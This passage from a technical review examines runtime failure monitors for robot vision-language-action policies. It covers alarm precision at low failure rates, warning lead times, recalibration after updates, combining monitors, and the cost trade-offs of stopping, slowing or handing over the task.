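$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) \ge \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

For the limits in the table, this gives 71%, but the figure is that high mainly because more than half of the LIBERO-X runs failed. If only 10% had failed, the guaranteed figure under the same formula would be just 16%.

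The most common failure in LIBERO-X was acting on the wrong object, which accounted for 37% of failures. This became apparent after 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 12.0 seconds for a failed grasp, so a monitor has the least time to warn of the failures most relevant to a target readout. VLA-TuG predicts which of seven types of failure will occur, but on unfamiliar tasks its balanced accuracy at the first alarm was only 20% to 26%, compared with 14% for guessing. Its alarms are therefore much better evidence that something will go wrong than that the arm is going for the wrong object.

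Training and calibrating a detector on more varied conditions can also prepare it for unfamiliar ones. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) gave the SAFE detector additional runs with distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions. Detection improved with every policy they tested. With π0 on a real robot, the F1 score averaged over a range of thresholds rose from 0.41 to 0.54. However, a rule that predicted failure every time would have scored 0.73, since most of these runs failed.

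### Warning while the robot can still recover

Even an alarm that comes before the visible mistake may be too late to prevent it. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured warnings against the moment when the robot could no longer recover. They recorded OpenVLA in 500 runs of the longer LIBERO-10 tasks, then restored saved simulator states from failed runs and let the policy try four more times from each. They defined the point of no return as the earliest tested moment from which all four attempts failed, as did all attempts from later moments.

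The prediction used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case at most 64 of 2,048. A logistic regression then predicted failure from the features averaged over the last 40 steps. Before the point of no return, it had an AUROC of 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79). The raw activations gave an AUROC of 0.65, with a largely overlapping interval. The table shows the effect of the alarm threshold.

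| Predicted probability of failure | Successes flagged | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

At LIBERO's usual speed of 20 steps per second, 70 steps of warning gives 3.5 seconds, enough time to halt an arm. But with the strictest threshold, the monitor missed two thirds of the failures or flagged them too late, and it still flagged one in seven successful runs.

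Much of the signal may also reflect which tasks are hard. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of runs on the easiest task and 12% on the hardest. Ranking the 500 runs only by the success rates of the ten tasks would give an AUROC of about 0.70, as calculated from the reported rates. Rogers and colleagues compared runs at matched times, which removes any advantage from knowing the elapsed time, but the comparison still mixed runs from different tasks.

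The point of no return is a rough estimate. Four attempts can all fail by chance even when recovery is fairly likely. Attempts that start late may also run out of time, so the researchers excluded points of no return after step 420. The estimate applies only to this policy, and a person who took over might still rescue the run.

Individual features give more information about what is happening than a single failure score does. Of the 30 runs in which one feature was most active, 29 failed. The feature was typically active while the gripper stayed almost still beside an object, often a moka pot that the robot never lifted. In these runs the robot had reached the right object but couldn't pick it up, so the feature predicted failures that didn't involve choosing the wrong target.

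On a physical robot running π0.5, a monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.84 with 13% false alarms. The interval for the AUROC is wide, from 0.64 to 1.00, because there were few attempts to learn from. One set of features did worse on the robot than in simulation, and the study tested whether the small sample was the reason. With equally few simulated OpenVLA runs, those features had median AUROCs of 0.86 to 1.00, compared with 0.70 and 0.60 on two real tasks. The study attributes the gap to how much of each failure was recorded. In simulation, about two thirds of the frames in a failed run came after things had gone wrong, while on the real robot an operator stopped the attempt within about two seconds.

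## What would a dependable advance warning require?

Suppose an operator wants an alarm that goes off when a robot arm is about to take hold of the wrong object, early enough to prevent it. Existing studies each test part of what such an alarm needs. A full test would have to do the following:

1. Name the event to prevent and the last moment at which someone can still prevent it.
2. Label every episode by the object the arm actually went for.
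3. Include episodes in which the arm competently goes for the wrong object.
4. Keep whole tasks and scenes out of training and calibration.
5. Compare the alarm with predictors that see nothing inside the policy.
6. Report lead time for every bad episode, including those with no alarm.
7. Repeat the calibration whenever the policy changes.

### The event and the deadline

The event that a warning must precede depends on the object. Touching a box of cream cheese does no harm, so the event can be the gripper closing on it. For a wine bottle, first contact is a better choice because a failed grasp can tip it. This happened three times when Darwish and colleagues gave OpenVLA unfamiliar instructions. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) also recommends defining the event, stating the time horizon and measuring alarm times against the decisive moment.

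The deadline depends on what the robot or operator can do after an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured this in simulation. They saved the state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps, restored each saved state and let the robot try to finish from there. In some attempts the policy simply continued. In others, the robot first ran a fixed recovery routine, in which it froze, lowered and released anything it was holding, and backed away. If $s_t$ is the saved state at time $t$ and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of available responses, the deadline is

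$$H = \max\left\{t : \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\text{success} \mid s_t, a) \ge \tau\right\},$$

the last moment at which the best response still succeeds with probability at least $\tau$. With $\tau$ at 0.5, only 14 of 66 failed episodes of OpenVLA-OFT had such a moment if the policy just continued. With the recovery routine as a second option, 34 did. In some other settings, the routine made success less likely.

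If the system responds to a wrong reach by asking a person, who takes five seconds to answer while the arm keeps moving, the warning must come five seconds earlier than it would for an automatic stop.

### Episodes for the test

Standard benchmarks check only whether the robot completed the requested task, so they don't record which object it went for instead. Darwish and colleagues had people review their 87 episodes with unfamiliar instructions. In 43 of them, OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training. The movement may look normal in such an episode, so an alarm triggered by hesitant or stalled movement could easily miss the error.

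Those 87 episodes can't show how often an alarm would interrupt good behaviour, because OpenVLA followed none of the instructions. A test needs both successes and failures, preferably with the same scene and instruction. Scenes with two swapped objects come closer, since π0.5 usually went to the requested object's old place but sometimes reached the object itself.

Testing a warning system only on held-out episodes of familiar tasks is too easy. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, VLA-TuG's score for timely detection fell from 67.8% on new episodes of familiar tasks to 39.0% on tasks that needed an unfamiliar skill, such as pushing a button.

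The alarm then has to beat baselines that don't use internal signals, on the same episodes, at the same moment and with the same false-alarm rate. A probe on the image and instruction predicted OpenVLA's goal about as well as a probe on the activations. Other baselines are the arm's movement, the scene's usual object and the elapsed time. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* removes the advantage of elapsed time in one test by giving the monitor only the first six or eight frames of each attempt. The length of the attempt then does no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50.

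### A timing budget

OGAM has a two-second settling period followed by a three-second confirmation window, so its earliest possible alarm comes at five seconds, too late to warn of a wrong grasp at four seconds.

A grasp at eight seconds leaves more time to stop the arm, but other delays reduce it. π0.5 produced new attention values only once a second in these tests, which could delay the alarm until the six-second mark. If the arm then takes another 0.2 seconds to halt, it stops 1.8 seconds before the grasp.

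The settling period affects only the start of an episode, but the three-second wait applies to every later target too. Suppose the arm puts down the first object, turns toward a wrong one at 10 seconds and grips it at 12. Even if its attention changes as it turns, the alarm comes at 13 seconds. With a shorter wait, the alarm would come sooner, but brief, harmless shifts of attention would trigger more stops.

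Average times can hide this problem. In LIBERO-X, the average for wrong-object failures was 5.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 7.2 seconds. Most likely, a few late failures raised the average and many others came much earlier. On the real robot, the average was 2.0 seconds, based on only three failures.

An average lead time can hide alarms that come too late. Suppose five alarms have lead times of 12, 4, −0.5, −1 and −2 seconds, where a negative number means that the alarm came after the deadline. Only two of the five came in time, even though the mean is 2.5 seconds. A useful report would give the share of all wrong grasps, including those with no alarm, that were flagged at least 0, 1, 2 and 5 seconds before the deadline.

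### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose a monitor with OGAM's rates for OpenVLA, 87% detection and 4.8% false stops, watches a robot that goes wrong in 1 episode out of 100. In 10,000 episodes, it would raise 0.87 × 100 = 87 true alarms and 0.048 × 9,900 ≈ 475 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be right. The table shows how this share changes if the robot goes wrong more or less often.

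| Episodes that go wrong | True alarms per 10,000 episodes | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 480 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 87 | 475 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 870 | 432 | 67% |

If wrong targets are ten times as common, two thirds of the alarms are correct, even with the same monitor. Improving the policy makes wrong targets rarer, so each alarm is less likely to be correct.

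The 4.8% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because it comes from 3 false stops in 63 successful episodes. The true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 13%. If 1 episode in 100 is bad, 47% of alarms would be right at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 6% at a 13% rate. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.88%.

### Recalibrating after an update

Further training changes a policy's activations, so a probe or threshold fitted to the old version may no longer work. Refitting takes little computation. VLA-TuG trains in 6.8 seconds on one graphics card, and labelling a failed episode costs about one cent.

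Collecting new episodes is the larger burden. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 0.88%, ordinary conformal calibration needs at least 113 successful episodes after every update. The real-robot tests of VLA-TuG had only 12 to 14 for each calibration, enough to guarantee a rate of about 7% at best. That was also too few for VLA-TuG's stricter method to guarantee both a false-alarm rate and a detection rate.

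External monitors can work with several policies, as *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* points out, but an updated policy may move differently and so still need a new threshold. *ActProbe* (2026) describes a monitor that uses only the robot's actions and a task label. The paper argues that internal features transfer poorly to new tasks because they mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, however, ActProbe scored lower on timely detection than the SAFE detector with memory, which reads activations, on all five simulated sets of unfamiliar tasks.

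### Combining monitors

Two monitors can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose each catches 80% of bad episodes and flags 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent. If an alarm requires both monitors, the pair catches 64% of bad episodes and flags 0.25% of good ones. If either is enough, the pair catches 96% and flags 9.75%. With 1 bad episode in 100, about 72% of alarms are correct under the first rule and 9% under the second. Real monitors often fail on the same episodes, which makes both rules less effective than this.

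*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which introduced the FIPER monitor, compares two rules for combining the monitor's image and action signals. Requiring both signals greatly reduced false alarms and still predicted 91% of failures. Accepting either signal gave earlier warnings, and the paper recommends considering that rule when a failure could injure someone or damage something expensive.

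*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses the more sensitive rule. One part of its monitor evaluates the current camera image, and another predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its proposed actions. With OpenVLA, the first alarm came 33% of the way through a failed episode on average, counting missed failures as 100%. The two parts used alone averaged 45% and 41%. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, at 77% for the two together and 74% and 76% for the parts alone.

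Neither part uses the policy's activations, so these results don't show what internal evidence would add. A version of the SAFE detector did clearly worse than ReAP with OpenVLA but about as well with π0. ReAP also needs both successful and failed episodes for training.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared internal and external evidence more directly. In simulation, a four-billion-parameter video model they fine-tuned on the same tasks had an AUROC of 0.922, slightly above their progress probe's 0.909. The video model took 550 milliseconds per reading, compared with 0.026 milliseconds for the probe.

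On a real robot, the better monitor depended on the task. When the robot put a knife in a bowl, the probe's AUROC for identifying failed moments was 0.80 and the video model's was 0.56. When it poured coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26 and the video model 0.53. With only 20 episodes per task, some of these differences may be due to chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the two signals complement each other, but they did not test a combination.

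### Predicting the result of the next grasp

A monitor can also predict the outcome of the actions the policy has just proposed. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) does this with a separate world model, which learned from unlabelled robot recordings how a compressed description of the camera images changes with each action. When the next action chunk includes closing the gripper, ContactGuard starts half a second before the closure and predicts the scene half a second after it. A linear probe then uses the predicted scene to estimate the probability that the grasp will fail. If that probability is too high, the robot keeps the gripper open.

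The researchers tested the monitor on 50 live grasps of each of four objects. After an abort, the robot waited five seconds and resumed the grasp, which showed whether the alarm had been right. The last two columns compare the world model with a probe given only images taken before the grasp.

| Object | Failed grasps caught | Good grasps aborted | AUROC with prediction | AUROC without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
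| Cup | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 0.960 | 0.829 |
| Box | 22 of 22 | 7 of 28 | 0.966 | 0.843 |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 | 3 of 28 | 0.930 | 0.833 |
| Towel | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0.904 | 0.862 |

A probe that also received the proposed actions but used no world model nearly matched ContactGuard on the box and did worse on the other objects. To check that the monitor responds to the actions, Zheng and colleagues kept the images from a successful grasp but substituted actions from a failed one. The predicted probability of failure rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the object.

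In total, ContactGuard caught 87% of failures and aborted 12% of good grasps. Since almost half the test grasps failed, 86% of its aborts were correct. If only 1 grasp in 100 failed and the error rates stayed the same, only about 7% of its aborts would be correct.

ContactGuard needed about 250 labelled grasps per task. Each check took 22 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, so an automatic stop is feasible, but half a second of warning is too short for a person to step in. ContactGuard cannot finish the task after an abort.

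ContactGuard predicts whether the grasp will hold, so a firm grip on the wrong object would count as a success. It also doesn't receive the instruction. To warn of a wrong target, it would have to predict which object will end up in the gripper and compare that with the instruction.

### Training a head to mark the target

*GuidedVLA* adds attention heads to the π0 policy and trains one set to attend to the object the robot should grasp or the place where it should put that object. The extra training loss is $-\ln m$, where $m$ is the share of these heads' attention that falls on the labelled region. Raising the share from 10% to 80% lowers this loss from 2.3 to 0.22. Other heads learn the current skill or receive depth information.

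The share of attention on the object rose from 8.1% in ordinary π0 to 84.0%. With all the added heads, success on a harder version of LIBERO rose from 68.2% to 75.4%. On real robots, success rose from 55.8% to 75.8% with familiar scenes and from 44.2% to 67.5% with distracting objects. Success with reworded instructions did not improve (63.1% before and 62.6% after), so the new heads apparently didn't help the policy interpret the request.

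The method requires retraining the policy on labelled recordings. Software does most of the labelling. Annotating 50 episodes took about four minutes, compared with 43.5 minutes by hand. People still checked the results and corrected about 8% of the episodes.

The researchers tested the object heads as a way to improve performance, not as an alarm. In successful demonstrations, the person goes for the labelled object, so training includes no examples of a wrong target. The new heads' output is added to that of the original attention, so the arm could still follow the original attention to the wrong object while the new heads mark the requested one. In general, a readout that becomes a training target may stop tracking what it originally measured.

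### Choosing the response and the threshold

A false alarm may cost a few seconds or a whole new attempt, depending on the response. Let $p$ be the share of episodes that go wrong, $d$ the share of those that the monitor catches, $S$ the average saving from a true alarm and $C$ the average cost of a false one. In a simplified form of the condition that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive, acting on the alarms pays only if the false-alarm rate is below

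$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{C}.$$

If 1 episode in 100 is bad, and a warning system detects 87% of bad episodes with a false alarm rate of 4.8%, it will raise about 5.5 false alarms for every true one. To be worth using, the system's true alarms would each have to prevent about 5.5 times as much harm as a false alarm causes.

In the simulations, the response to an alarm was to stop the robot and start again. Stopping a failed attempt saves the rest of that attempt, but a false alarm requires a reset and another full attempt. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the false-alarm rate could therefore be no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of detection and timing, but acting on their alarms gave no net saving over never intervening in any of 15 comparisons.

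These calculations count only time and resets. If a wrong grasp could break a bottle, a true alarm would be worth much more, and if an alarm only slowed the arm, a false alarm would waste much less time. The table gives an invented example in seconds of work. Slowing the arm saves less because it gives a second check time to work but prevents only some of the wrong grasps.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Saving from a true alarm | Share of alarms that must be right |
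|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the arm | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Ask a person | 15 | 60 | 20% |
| Stop and start again | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Hand the task over | 90 | 60 | 60% |

The last column is $C/(S+C)$. Only slowing down is worthwhile if 15% of alarms are right, while all four responses are worthwhile if 67% are. If a wrong grasp would cause an hour's worth of damage, stopping is worthwhile even when only 2% of alarms are right. An operator could therefore set a lower threshold for slowing the arm than for stopping it.

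Asking for help takes time, and *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) notes that human intervention is sometimes unnecessary or even harmful. It presents a robot that learns from past data to send an alert when it can't make progress alone and a person is likely to improve the outcome. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends reporting both how often a monitor intervenes and how often the robot then succeeds. A monitor that stopped every episode would catch every failure but prevent the robot from finishing any task.

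The type of failure can also guide the response. VLA-TuG's developers suggest preparing for the riskiest of the three failure types that their monitor ranks as most likely. In one demonstration, an alarm paused the policy before it put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a drainer. The system moved the gripper toward the correct compartment, and the policy then finished the task. The researchers did not measure how often such corrections work.

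Stopping isn't always the safest response. When Darwish and colleagues told OpenVLA to put the rack in the stove, it switched the stove on and left it unattended. An alarm that only froze the arm at that point would have left the stove on, so the robot would also have had to call a person.
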